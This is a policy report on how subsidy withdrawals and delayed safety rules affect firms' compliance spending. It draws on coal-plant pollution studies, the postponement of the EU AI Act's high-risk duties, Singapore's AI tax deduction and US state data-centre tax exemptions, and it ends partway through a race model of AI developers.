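Paying the supplier directly would recreate a weakness of the insulation programme, especially if the clinic pays nothing. The supplier would earn more by installing more systems, and the clinic would have little reason to complain about a poor one. Requiring the clinic to pay a share would help only if the clinic can tell good work from bad. A clinic without technical staff may be no better at judging an AI system than householders were at judging ceiling insulation.

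Faults in AI systems are easier to correct in some ways. A supplier can fix its software for every customer at once, whereas insulation inspectors had to climb into each roof. A clinic can also limit the damage from a rushed launch by letting staff use the system only for drafts at first, if the rules count that as being in use. But one faulty update can affect every customer on the same day, and people inspecting AI systems have no long-established equivalent of a wiring code to check against.

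The Australian record therefore gives less reason to worry about closing dates alone than about subsidies that bring in inexperienced suppliers before anyone can check them. A deployer facing a closing date is most at risk when it must also hire a new supplier, train its staff and find a tester in the same few weeks.

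## Spending on compliance when a rule may not last

Governments withdraw rules as well as subsidies, and a firm that expects the government to delay or drop a safety rule may put off spending on compliance. The closest evidence comes from American coal plants, where pollution controls, like much safety investment, cost the owner money and mainly protect other people. Two studies compare plants whose owners doubted that an air pollution rule would apply to them with plants whose owners had less reason to doubt it. The studies reach opposite conclusions about whether this doubt increases pollution.

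### Scrubbers and the Clean Air Interstate Rule

In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced a rule to cut sulphur dioxide from coal plants in 28 eastern states. Plants already had to give up one permit for each ton they emitted. From 2010, plants in these states would have to give up two, but permits from before 2010 would still cover a full ton each. A plant that cut its pollution early could therefore save permits for later or sell them.

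Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of this area, argued in court that their pollution barely affected other states. Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, used this challenge to study the effect of doubt about whether a rule will apply. Other lawsuits threatened the whole rule, but only plants in these three states also had a chance of being exempted while the rule stood elsewhere. In December 2008 the court exempted Minnesota but not Florida or Texas.

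A plant can cut its sulphur emissions by installing a scrubber, which cleans the exhaust gas, or by burning low-sulphur coal. A scrubber costs a lot to build and little to run. Low-sulphur coal adds to the plant's fuel costs every year, but the plant can stop buying it.

Suppose a scrubber costs $100 million and removes the need for permits. Without one, a plant pays $30 million for permits while the court deliberates. After the ruling, permits cost $120 million if the rule applies and $40 million if it doesn't, so the owner would then build a scrubber only if the rule applies. An owner certain that it will apply should build at once, because waiting would only add $30 million in permits to the cost of the scrubber. If the owner puts the chance at 30%, waiting costs $88 million on average, less than building now. The two choices cost the same at 50%.

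The plants behaved much as in this example. Between 2004 and 2009, the average emission rate fell by 11% in the three states that had sued, compared with 23% in the other states under the rule and 7% in states outside it. Among coal units without a scrubber in 2004, those in the three states that had sued were 12 percentage points less likely to install one by 2009. In 2010, about when scrubbers ordered after the ruling would have been ready, units in Texas and Florida became more likely than others to install one. None of Minnesota's nine units without scrubbers installed one in the next two years.

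Plants in the three states were already newer and cleaner, so they had less to gain from a scrubber. Dorsey compared them with units of similar age and emission rate elsewhere and still found a gap. Companies with plants both inside and outside the three states also cut emissions less at the plants inside. When an earlier sulphur programme tightened in 2000, plants in the three states had responded like those elsewhere, so a lasting reluctance to cut pollution is unlikely to explain the gap.

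Doubt about whether a rule would last had about a third as much effect on utilities that could charge customers for their investments as on plants that sold power in an open market, although this comparison covers only Texas. AI companies that can pass compliance costs on to their customers might also be less inclined to delay that spending.

Dorsey's estimate of the cost of this uncertainty fell from $386 million in the first draft to $252 million in the April 2017 draft and $124 million in the published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019). The April 2017 figure is the extra $333 million that plants in Texas and Florida spent on permits, which earlier scrubbers would have saved, minus the $81 million in capital costs that Minnesota's plants avoided. The published version also finds that plants less likely to face the rule cut pollution by 13% less. The cost is much less certain than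 the delay, which appears in every version.

### Why doubt about a mercury rule reduced pollution

In *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2022) studied a rule that led many owners to close their coal generators. In 2012 the EPA finalised limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants, which generators effectively had to meet by 2016. Several states sued, and in 2015 the Supreme Court asked the EPA for a better justification but left the rule in place.

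Some states already had their own mercury rules. There was little doubt that these would last, because legislators had passed them or regulators had negotiated them with plant owners. Gowrisankaran and colleagues compared 93 generators under these state rules with 217 under the federal rule. The choices of the 93 helped to show what it costs to install controls or close when a rule is certain. If the 217 installed controls or closed less often than their costs and the electricity market would explain, their owners presumably doubted that the federal rule would last.

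By this reasoning, owners put the chance of enforcement at about 100% in 2012, 74% in 2013 and 43% in 2014, then almost 100% in 2015. The 2014 figure is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 8% to 78%, and Gowrisankaran and colleagues treat the 2012 figure with caution. State rules were weaker than the federal one, but the estimates fall and recover in the same way whether or not the model allows federal compliance to cost more.

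They then simulated an earlier decision on whether the government would enforce the rule, keeping the chance of enforcement at 79%, the average of the four estimates. Deciding in 2012 instead of 2016 would have raised the generators' profits by $1.39 billion, or 2.1%. It would also have left 3.3% more generators running in 2016 and raised sulphur dioxide pollution by 6.6% over 30 years. The extra pollution would have caused between $652 million and $1.776 billion in harm, which could be less or more than the gain in profits.

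An example shows why certainty would have kept more generators open. A court has a 50% chance of upholding a rule that requires $200 million of controls, so the rule costs an owner $100 million on average. The table shows what two owners do if they must decide before the ruling and if they can wait for it.

| Future profit without the rule | Decision before the ruling | Decision after the ruling |
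|---|---|---|
| $150 million | Stays open | Closes only if the court upholds the rule |
| $50 million | Closes | Closes only if the court upholds the rule |

An early ruling makes the more profitable generator more likely to close and the less profitable one less likely to. With a 79% chance of enforcement, the rule's expected cost is $158 million, so even the more profitable owner would close without waiting for the court. Many real generators were in this position because cheap natural gas had cut their profits. In the four years before enforcement, 69 of the generators under the federal rule closed and 14 installed controls. Under the state rules, 5 closed and 30 installed controls.

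The two studies are compatible because the owners faced different choices. Most of the plants Dorsey studied would keep running either way, so uncertainty about the rule delayed their scrubbers and they polluted more. Many owners facing the mercury rule were close to shutting down, and uncertainty led some to close generators they would have kept if they had known the rule would not last. Gowrisankaran and colleagues note that the result would reverse if closure were unlikely.

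AI deployers probably resemble Dorsey's plants more closely. A firm that would use an AI system with or without a rule has reason to delay expensive checks until it knows whether the law requires them. Uncertainty about whether the rule will last might also discourage a firm from launching a system that would be unprofitable under it. But the firm could launch the system later if the rule fell, whereas closing a coal generator is hard to undo. The safety benefit of uncertainty is therefore likely to be smaller and more temporary in AI.

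### How managers respond to news of AI regulation

Experiments with managers offer more direct evidence on AI, although they measure plans instead of spending. Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?*, ran a randomised online experiment with more than a thousand US managers. Some read about regulation, such as a general AI law, rules from an agency that oversees their industry or a data privacy law, while others read nothing about regulation.

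Managers who read about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency, but were less inclined to adopt AI. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy, including ethical issues, and less on training employees and buying AI software. Some of this shift might not improve safety, since untrained employees are less likely to notice an AI system's mistakes.

If managers shift money towards ethics when they hear about a rule, they might shift some back when they hear it has been postponed. The experiment did not test this, because nobody told the managers that a rule had been delayed. The shift back may be smaller, since a firm that has already written an ethics policy has little reason to discard it. Managers can also state an intention without acting on it, and those who have just read about a law may want to seem responsible.

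### The postponement of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, border control and critical infrastructure. Companies that sell these systems must manage risks and show that the systems comply. Organizations that use them must arrange human oversight, keep records and tell workers when the systems are used on them.

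These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts, as the law firm Cooley (2025) explains. A regulation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in June 2026 postponed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

Firms learned late that the EU AI Act's August 2026 deadline would change. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed changes to the Act, but talks broke down on 28 April 2026. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* then advised employers to keep preparing for August. Negotiators agreed on 7 May, and Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification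 of EU rules*. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. A company that had begun a year of preparation in August 2025 would have done almost all the work by then.

#### Reasons for the delay

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives mainly practical reasons for postponing the original date. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Without a standard, the company has to interpret the law itself and may need to redo the work when the standard appears. According to the regulation, keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs.

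The Council of the EU's press release on the adoption, *Artificial Intelligence*, adds an economic reason, presenting the change as a step towards a more competitive Europe. This may affect firms' expectations, because the argument that the duties hold back European companies could be just as persuasive in December 2027, whereas the lack of standards stops being an excuse once they are published.

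#### Objections to the delay

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. In Raposo's view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a delay leaves those demands largely in place. If enough companies and politicians agree, they may press for another change before the new date.

The delay also leaves the people the Act was meant to protect with fewer safeguards, although the regulation's preamble says that the changes will not reduce protection. A job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring system in 2027 can't rely on the high-risk duties, which would have applied under the original date. Laws on discrimination and personal data still apply, but they don't require the same checks before a company sells the system.

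The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption predates the postponement, which gives companies another 16 months to qualify for it. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design in 2029 without meeting the duties, while a rival that launches in January 2028 has to comply. Even exempt systems must comply by August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities.

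The exemption resembles the deadline for an expiring subsidy, because companies gain by launching before the date. It may also discourage a company from redesigning its system to make it safer, since a significant redesign would end the exemption. Most AI products change so often that few may keep it for long.

The legislators kept the requirement that, from August 2026, deployers tell customers when they are using a chatbot (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). The new regulation also bans, from December 2026, AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent.

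### Whether firms kept preparing

It is unclear whether companies cut their compliance budgets after the postponement, because the available surveys mostly measure readiness. The employment law firm Littler surveyed more than 400 European business leaders, lawyers and personnel managers in late 2025. Of these, 18% said their organisation was very prepared for the AI Act and 20% said it was not prepared at all, so many firms were behind before any delay became law.

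The compliance company Ethisphere surveyed 134 mostly large organisations in June and July 2026 about how their ethics and compliance teams use AI. While 85% had a written AI policy, only 32% monitored or audited how AI tools were used, and 15% required staff to document work done with AI. Only 11% felt very prepared to answer questions from a regulator, auditor or board member. Written policies cost less than monitoring, so these figures are consistent with firms starting with the cheaper parts of compliance. They may also reflect how new the tools are, since 91% said their team's use of AI had increased over the previous six months.

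When Ethisphere asked what was holding back responsible adoption of AI, only 2% of respondents named regulatory uncertainty. Far more named concerns about accuracy and confidential data. This suggests that moving a deadline may have less effect than legislators or critics expect. However, the question was about adopting AI, not paying for safeguards, and a team can be untroubled by an uncertain rule because it hasn't yet spent anything on complying with it.

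Customers may keep up some of the pressure to comply even when a legal deadline moves. Sharma, in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, argues that companies buying AI will continue to ask suppliers for evidence of how their systems work, but warns that some suppliers may use the extra time to postpone preparing it. These questions would protect the buyer better than they would protect a job applicant, who doesn't choose the system.

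### What early compliers lose

A company that prepared for the August 2026 deadline has paid for work that its rivals can still put off. Suppose a company that sells hiring software spent €300,000 on risk management and record-keeping, and pays €100,000 a year to maintain them. A rival does the same work just in time for December 2027. Over those 16 months, the early company pays about €133,000 more in running costs, and at 8% interest, spending the €300,000 sooner costs it about another €32,000. That leaves it about €165,000 worse off than its rival, before counting any benefit from the checks. If the standards require it to redo a quarter of the initial work, it loses another €75,000.

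A company that complied early could reduce its loss by suspending the checks until 2027, which would save money but reduce safety. It has less reason to do so if the checks catch costly mistakes or help it win customers. The value of early compliance therefore depends partly on how much of it would have been worth doing without the law.

A coal plant owner in Minnesota who built a scrubber straight away would have paid to meet a rule that never applied there, and would have gained only any savings on permits. Some other owners installed mercury controls under a 2005 federal rule, which a court struck down in 2008. The EPA replaced it in 2012 with the broader rule that Gowrisankaran and colleagues studied, so at least some of that equipment may have become useful again. Checks on a fast-changing AI system would be less likely to stay useful for that long.

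Governments can protect companies that comply early without keeping an unworkable deadline. They could accept assessments that companies completed before the standards were ready, at least for a few years, or let companies register early and advertise that they have complied. Either measure would make it less risky to prepare for the next deadline.

### When a postponement damages credibility

The loss to early compliers affects how companies prepare for the new date. Suppose the same rival considers waiting until it is certain the duties will begin. Waiting costs it an extra €60,000 in rushed work if the date stays the same, but saves it about €165,000 if legislators postpone the duties for another 16 months. Waiting is then cheaper on average if the rival thinks the chance of another postponement is above 27%. A regulator can therefore lose much of its influence over spending even if most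 companies expect it to keep to the date.

Expecting a rule to be postponed can be self-fulfilling. If many companies hold off on compliance, legislators will face thousands of unprepared firms at the next deadline and have a stronger reason to postpone again. This is a form of time inconsistency in which the government fails to carry out a threat.

But keeping the original date could also have damaged the regulators' credibility, because companies in countries without a working authority could have ignored the duties without consequence. Rushed compliance can also be dangerous. Australian solar installers had to fit rooftop switches at three months' notice, and some of the switches caught fire. A postponement may make a rule more credible if it gives authorities time to become able to enforce it.

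A delay probably does the least harm when the government announces it early and gives a temporary reason. The EU's reason, that standards were not ready, is temporary, but the final decision came only about five weeks before the old deadline. The legislators set fixed new dates, which companies can plan for. Tying the start to the publication of standards would have avoided another deadline without standards, but companies would have had to guess when the duties would begin.

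The mercury rule gives some reason to think that confidence can return quickly. Owners' estimate of the chance of enforcement rose from 43% to nearly 100% within a year, as the rule survived in court and the deadline approached. Owners also seemed confident in 2012, four years after a court had struck down the previous mercury rule, which suggests that one failure need not discredit the next attempt, although the 2012 estimate is less reliable. But courts had created the doubt about the mercury rules, and the EPA kept trying to enforce them. In the EU, the legislators themselves moved the date, so companies may be slower to trust the new one.

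Before the duties begin, companies will get some indication of whether the new dates are realistic. The European Commission must publish guidelines on combining the Act with product safety law by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for listed uses begin. If the Commission misses the second deadline, companies will be able to repeat the argument that won a delay in 2026.

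## Government support for AI adoption and data centres, and its withdrawal

Governments have postponed rules on AI and have also started to withdraw support for it. Support for firms that use AI comes as grants, loans and tax deductions, while support for data centre operators comes mainly as sales tax exemptions. Most withdrawals of support so far have been in the United States and have involved data centres.

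### Singapore's tax deduction

Singapore has not reversed its support for AI adoption. Firms can deduct 400% of up to S$50,000 of AI spending for each of two assessment years. A firm that spends the maximum saves S$34,000 in tax each year, which reduces its net cost to S$16,000 a year. Over both years, it saves S$68,000.

Under the Parliament of Singapore's *Finance (Income Taxes) Bill* (2026), firms can deduct 400% of their first S$50,000 of qualifying spending. The new deduction provides 300% if the firm can already deduct the cost as an ordinary expense, and the full 400% if it can't.

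A firm can claim the deduction for subscribing to or licensing an AI system, and for outside services that help it develop, deploy, operate or maintain one. It can't claim for hardware or for spending that a government grant covers. The deduction is worth little to a firm with no taxable profit. Firms can exchange some other innovation deductions for cash, but *Enterprise Innovation Scheme (EIS)*, a guide from the tax authority IRAS, excludes AI spending from this option.

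A firm could probably claim the enhanced deduction for paying an outside company to test its AI system, since the examples of eligible services include compliance and training. It couldn't claim the deduction for its own employees' time. After tax, S$10,000 paid to an outside tester costs the firm S$3,200, while the same amount paid to an employee who reads the system's answers before customers see them costs S$8,300. The scheme therefore favours outside checks even where an employee would catch more mistakes. A firm that already spends S$50,000 on subscriptions gets only the ordinary deduction for either kind of check.

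The closing date could also affect safety spending. For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, the scheme covers spending in 2026 and 2027. The rules don't require the system to be in use by then, so a firm can buy a licence in December 2027 and test the system before launching it. But if it pays for the tests in 2028, they will cost S$8,300 after tax instead of S$3,200, so a firm that wants the subsidy for its tests has to order them early.

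The government announced the deduction in its 2026 budget, but the bill did not reach parliament until 8 September. Firms that bought AI systems that year before then had only the announcement to rely on. The bill also lets the government exclude particular systems, services or expenses by issuing rules, so it could narrow the scheme without passing another law.

### Whether adoption subsidies work

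Canada's C$4 billion Digital Adoption Program paid for consultants to write digital plans for businesses and offered loans to carry them out. *Canada Can't Subsidize Its Way to AI Adoption* (Wang, 2026), an article for the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, reports that more than 15,000 businesses received planning grants but only about 5,000 went on to get loans. The government abruptly cancelled key parts of the programme two years early, after spending less than a fifth of the budget.

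Spain cut its solar tariffs because far too many people had claimed them. Canada's programme drew too few claims, and most of the savings from cancelling it were money the government had failed to spend. Britain similarly scrapped Help to Grow: Digital, which offered a 50% discount on approved software, after spending barely 7% (about £21 million) of a budget of nearly £300 million.

Wang argues that such programmes fail because cost is not the main obstacle. More than three-quarters of Canadian businesses with no plans to adopt AI say it isn't relevant to what they do, and a lower price won't change that. Wang would prefer governments to show firms working examples and help them choose tools. Singapore does this alongside a grant for up to half the cost of approved AI tools, publishing digital roadmaps for 22 industries and offering free advice. The share of its small and medium-sized firms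 using AI rose from 4.2% to 14.5% in a year.

The evidence doesn't show that subsidies are useless. Singapore subsidised AI too, so comparing it with Britain suggests that a subsidy works better with advice, not that firms don't need the money. AI tools were improving everywhere, so some of Singapore's growth would probably have happened anyway. The Canadian survey answer comes from firms that don't plan to adopt AI, and a subsidy may matter more to undecided firms. Canadian firms had to repay the loans but not the planning grants, which may partly explain why fewer took the loans. Wang acknowledges that demonstrations are slow to produce results. Germany has one of the most developed networks of demonstration centres, but only 26% of its firms used AI in 2025, compared with 42% in Denmark.

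If Wang is right, withdrawing an adoption subsidy does less harm than the subsidy's size suggests, because firms with a good use for AI will keep using it, though they might cut back on checks. The Canadian figures also suggest that a government that pays for plans may get little else. A grant for writing an AI safety policy could have the same result, especially as most large organisations in Ethisphere's survey already had a written policy and far fewer monitored how staff used AI.

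Canada is trying again with a strategy to raise the share of businesses using AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034. It includes C$500 million in financing through a public development bank and another C$500 million through regional agencies. Firms that remember the last programme have some reason to doubt this one will run its full term.

It is unclear whether Japan still offers its tax credit for digital investment. The credit was due to expire in March 2025, but the OECD lists it as extended for three years, with the minimum investment raised from ¥20 million to ¥100 million. However, the OECD entry gives 30% as the rate for an alternative write-off and then describes a cut from 40% to 35%, so it may combine two schemes. If the credit expired on schedule, there was no reversal. If the entry is correct, a firm planning to spend ¥50 million can no longer claim the credit, but existing recipients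 may have lost nothing.

### Why American states are turning against data centre exemptions

The cost of the states' open-ended exemptions has risen rapidly. Georgia's exemption cost about $10 million in 2020. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026) reported a state audit's forecast that it would cost $625 million in the next fiscal year. Virginia's was worth $1.6 billion in the latest fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026).

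Local opposition, as well as cost, can lead politicians to oppose the exemption. Matt Brass, a Republican state senator in Georgia, voted for it in 2018 but led an attempt to repeal it in 2026. He said that opposition to a proposed $17 billion data centre campus near his home "probably flipped me 100% on the issue". Residents objected to the noise, the loss of countryside and possible effects on water supplies and electricity bills. This fits the Belgian evidence that a visible subsidy can turn the neighbours of its recipients against the government.

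The industry replies that data centres bring jobs and property tax revenue, and that operators invested because of the exemption. Kenny Mullins, who represents building workers in Georgia, said ending it in 2027 instead of 2032 would break a promise to the industry and its workers. Governor Brian Kemp vetoed an earlier repeal in 2024, partly because it would undermine investments that companies had already made.

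### Arizona's two-week rush

Arizona's exemption dates from 2013. It frees a data centre from sales tax on equipment for up to 10 years, or 20 for some redevelopment projects. To qualify, an operator must invest $50 million within five years, or $25 million in smaller counties.

In January 2026 Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, proposed abolishing the exemption. She and the Republican-controlled legislature settled on a three-year freeze on new applications (Axios, *Bipartisan budget includes Trump tax cuts and data center subsidy moratorium*, 2026). The state's House Democrats argued that "billionaire-owned data centers" should not get special treatment while families struggled with the cost of living. John Kavanagh, the Republican majority leader in the state Senate, defended the compromise, which preserved companies' existing incentives (Kirwan, *Kavanagh Defends Data Center Tax-Break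 Freeze in Budget Deal*, 2026).

Hobbs signed the budget in mid-June, and the freeze began on 1 July. The state received 113 applications for the data centre tax break between 15 and 30 June, compared with 123 in the previous 13 years, according to Axios' *Two-week surge in data center tax break applications rivals 13-year total*.

Russell Smoldon, a lobbyist for the industry group Data Center Coalition, thought that close to half came from existing sites that wanted to expand. He thought the rest came mostly from landowners with no tenants or firm plans, and doubted that most of these would lead to a data centre. Hobbs's spokesperson said that nobody would decide to build a data centre just because the freeze was coming.

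If both are right, the rush mainly affected who can claim the exemption if they build, and hardly changed what companies will build. Applicants had to submit their paperwork by the deadline but then had five years to invest, so applying kept their options open with little commitment. The rush is the clearest example so far of companies responding to the withdrawal of an AI-related incentive, and it follows the pattern of other subsidies that governments closed only to newcomers. It is not evidence of careless construction, because nobody had to build anything in those two weeks.

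The rush could still be expensive for Arizona. The governor's office expected the freeze to save $57 million, or about $19 million a year. The Phoenix Focal's *Arizona Data Center Tax Break Costs Soar 15,443% Since 2017* (2026) puts the exemption's cost at $55.9 million in the latest fiscal year. The state had approved 83 data centres before the rush, so the average cost was about $670,000 each. At that average, the saving would disappear if 28 data centres applied in June that would otherwise have applied during the freeze. Fewer would be enough if the new ones are larger, but any that never go ahead would cost the state nothing. An advocacy group that had campaigned for full repeal still expected the state to save at least $57 million.

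It isn't clear how many of the 113 applications the state approved. It had 60 days to decide on each one. If it approved them at its earlier rate, about 76 would succeed. The Phoenix Focal's *Arizona's Data Center Tax Break Moratorium Draws 107 Applications in Two Weeks* (2026) reports 107 approvals, but that figure could cover either the whole period since 2013, in which case the state approved only 24 of the late applications, or the rush alone, in which case it approved nearly all of them.

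The freeze gives an advantage to companies that already have the exemption. Tenants of approved data centres may still be able to buy equipment tax-free, according to DMA, a tax consultancy, so an AI company looking for space has a reason to prefer an approved building to a new one. But the Phoenix television station ABC15 reports that the freeze also covers renewals, so an operator whose exemption runs out in 2027 can't apply for another until mid-2029.

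Companies can't be sure that the programme will reopen then. In November 2026 Democrats won control of both houses of the legislature, helped by a backlash against data centres (Priest, 2026, *Data center regulation could be first test of Arizona’s new Democratic trifecta*). The party had wanted full repeal and no longer needs Republican votes to pass it.

### Washington's cut for existing data centres

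In the opposite of grandfathering, Washington State operators pay sales tax from July 2026 when they replace or refurbish equipment in existing data centres, while new data centres keep their exemption. Governor Ferguson signed the law about three months before it took effect (Plautz, 2026, *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*).

This change is retroactive but milder than Spain's cuts, because it applies only to future purchases. But operators replace equipment every three to five years, so the tax can soon become a large part of what they pay. Suppose an operator buys $100 million of servers and replaces them twice at the same price. With a 7% sales tax, it would have expected the exemption to save it $21 million. If the state taxes both replacements, the operator saves only $7 million.

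The state has a short-term reason to treat operators this way, because a company that could have built in another state can't easily leave once its building is finished. This is a form of time inconsistency, and a company considering a new site in Washington might reasonably expect the same treatment after building there. GeekWire (2026) reports that Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition warned of "uncertainty within the state's business climate".

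The law's sponsor, Senator Noel Frame, said lawmakers had to make hard choices to balance the budget. The state expects the change to raise $63.1 million in the current two-year budget period and $143.9 million in the next. Ferguson's later plan would also end the exemption for new data centres, which would remove the odd preference for newcomers but change the same incentive a second time.

### Virginia's compromise

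Virginia's tax exemption for data centres began in 2010 and was due to run until 2035. In early 2026 the state Senate proposed ending it on 1 January 2027. The House of Delegates wanted to keep it, but only for data centres that met new energy and environmental standards, which would have banned most carbon-emitting generators on site and set targets for clean power.

The Data Center Coalition called the House's standards unattainable and said they would disqualify many existing data centres, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia General Assembly proposes to eliminate sales and use tax exemption* (2026). Either proposal would therefore have been a retroactive change, because an operator that cannot meet the standards loses the exemption just as it would under repeal.

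Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats opposed repealing the exemption because it would break a state promise and damage Virginia's image with businesses, The Franklin News-Post reports. After a dispute that held up the budget for four months, the two sides agreed to keep the exemption and tax data centres' electricity instead. From July 2026 operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the tax raises more than $600 million in a year, the state refunds the excess, according to the law firm Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026).

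A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock would pay about $9.6 million a year before any refund. If the tax raised the full $600 million, it would recover 37.5% of what the exemption cost in the latest fiscal year. An operator still filling its building with servers may gain more from the exemption than it loses to the tax, but one that has just finished buying them gains little more from the exemption until it replaces them.

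Virginia kept the exemption it had promised but took some of the money back through a new tax. Spain did something similar in 2012 with its 7% levy on power plants, although it later abolished the feed-in tariffs too. Investors who look only at whether a subsidy still exists would miss such changes. Still, the compromise spared operators a sudden loss of the whole exemption, and the revenue cap limits how much the new tax can collect from them in total.

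The dispute is not over. Louise Lucas, who chairs the Senate's finance committee, said she would keep trying to end the exemption.

### The reversals by type

More than a dozen other states were curtailing or rewriting their exemptions by March 2026. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker paused new tax incentives from July after legislators failed to agree on a data centre bill, according to MultiState (2026), which tracks state legislation. He could also restart them without a vote, so companies in Illinois have even less idea what to expect. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas has promised to work with the legislature on repeal in 2027, which gives operators there a reason to buy equipment before then. Alabama has set an end date of 31 July 2028 for new applications and guaranteed the incentives of projects approved before then, according to the law firm Vorys.

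The table classes these changes and the Canadian and British ones by the type they most resemble.

| Place | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Cancelled key parts of a digital adoption programme two years early | Sudden closure to newcomers |
| Britain | Scrapped a software discount with most of the budget unspent | Sudden closure to newcomers |
| Arizona | Froze new applications and renewals for three years | Sudden closure to newcomers, with a possible renewal |
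| Illinois | Paused new agreements by the governor's order | Sudden closure to newcomers, with a possible renewal |
| Washington | Ended the exemption for replacement equipment in existing data centres | Retroactive change |
| Virginia | Kept the exemption but taxed electricity | No formal reversal, but similar to a retroactive change |
| Alabama | Set a closing date and protected existing projects | Planned ending, not a reversal |

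The classification is approximate. Arizona's freeze could come to resemble the stop-start pattern of the American wind credit if the state reopens the programme in 2029 and later closes it again. Companies that expect the programme to reopen have a reason to delay projects, while those that expect a permanent repeal would build elsewhere or go ahead without the programme's support.

None of these changes gradually lowered the subsidy rate for newcomers, which is the mildest type of reversal. A sales tax exemption is usually all or nothing, but a state could phase one out by taxing a rising share of each purchase. If Arizona had taxed 10% of the cost of new data centres' equipment in the first year and 20% in the second, companies would have had little reason to submit 113 applications in two weeks.

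### How much the money could matter

Companies invested more than $80 billion in Virginia's data centres over two years, or about $40 billion a year, so the $1.6 billion exemption was worth about 4% of their annual investment. The $57 million that Arizona hoped to save over three years is about 0.3% of the cost of the $17 billion campus proposed in Georgia.

Even a small saving can decide where a company builds. DLA Piper cites findings by Virginia's legislative auditors and tax department that at least 90% of data centre investment there was due to the exemption. Georgia's audit found that about 70% of data centre construction would have happened without one, so only about 30% was due to it. If 90% of Virginia's $40 billion a year depended on the exemption, the state gave up about 4 cents for each extra dollar of investment, but if only 30% did, it gave up about 13 cents.

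Both estimates might be right for their own state. When dozens of states offer an exemption, one that withdraws it can lose projects to the others. Much of the investment that Virginia's exemption attracts may therefore have otherwise gone to another state, in which case the country as a whole gains much less than Virginia does. For the same reason, a reversal in one state probably does little to slow AI development. If most states repealed their exemptions together, companies would have fewer places to move to and less to gain by moving.

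The loss would affect AI developers mainly by raising the price of computing. If every operator lost an exemption worth 4% of its costs and passed on the full amount, a developer that rents $500 million of computing a year would pay about $20 million more. That could put pressure on other budgets, including safety. But the repeals so far cover only some states and often only newcomers, so the actual increase should be much smaller.

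Adoption incentives can cover a large part of a firm's spending on AI. If Singapore replaced its enhanced deduction with an ordinary one, the after-tax cost of S$50,000 of AI spending would rise from S$16,000 to S$41,500. A firm facing that increase would have to decide whether to drop AI, choose a cheaper system or do fewer checks.

### Safety conditions

None of the schemes described here appears to require firms to make their AI systems safe. Singapore's bill and the tax authority's guide set no testing or monitoring requirements for firms that claim the deduction. In March 2026 a member of parliament asked whether these firms should have to retrain workers before dismissing them. The government answered in the Ministry of Finance's *Encouraging Companies That Tap On Tax Deductions for AI Spending* (2026) that it imposed no such requirements because it didn't want to make the scheme too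 burdensome. The same argument would apply to safety tests.

Governments attach conditions when they care enough about the result. The ministry said that other Singaporean schemes for retraining workers and redesigning jobs pay only if companies meet certain objectives. Japan's credit required firms to get government approval for their digital plans. American data centre exemptions usually require a minimum investment, and some also require new jobs. Recent proposals add conditions on power, water and pollution, but not on what the AI models in the data centres do. Even a bill requiring operators to disclose their energy and water use did not pass Washington State's legislature after Microsoft opposed it.

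The incentives carry no safety conditions, so withdrawing them removes no direct legal protection, though firms that lose the money may spend less on safety. If a government did make safety tests a condition of support, ending the support would also end the requirement, and firms that had run the tests only to qualify could stop.

The easiest way to attach a condition to an AI subsidy may be through the list of approved products. Singapore's grant for small firms covers only AI tools that the government has approved, and South Korea's AI voucher programme matches small firms with vetted suppliers. A government could require evidence of testing before it approves a tool, which would put most of the work on the supplier instead of on thousands of small firms. This testing would cover only the general product, so a clinic, for example, would still need to test how the tool handled its own patients'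 letters.

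## Models of how subsidies change spending on AI safety

A subsidy with no safety conditions affects safety only by changing how much firms choose to spend on it. Researchers have modelled these choices as a race between developers, as a market in which several deployers buy from one developer, and as a partnership between one developer and one deployer. The models are theoretical, but they help identify when withdrawing a subsidy would lower safety and when it might raise it.

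### A race between developers

A data centre subsidy can make computing cheaper for developers, who can use it to make their AI models safer or more capable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this choice as a race in which all developers simultaneously decide how much computing to buy and how to split it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize, but if any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everyone bears a cost.

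Two equations describe what the computing achieves:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α / p^θ

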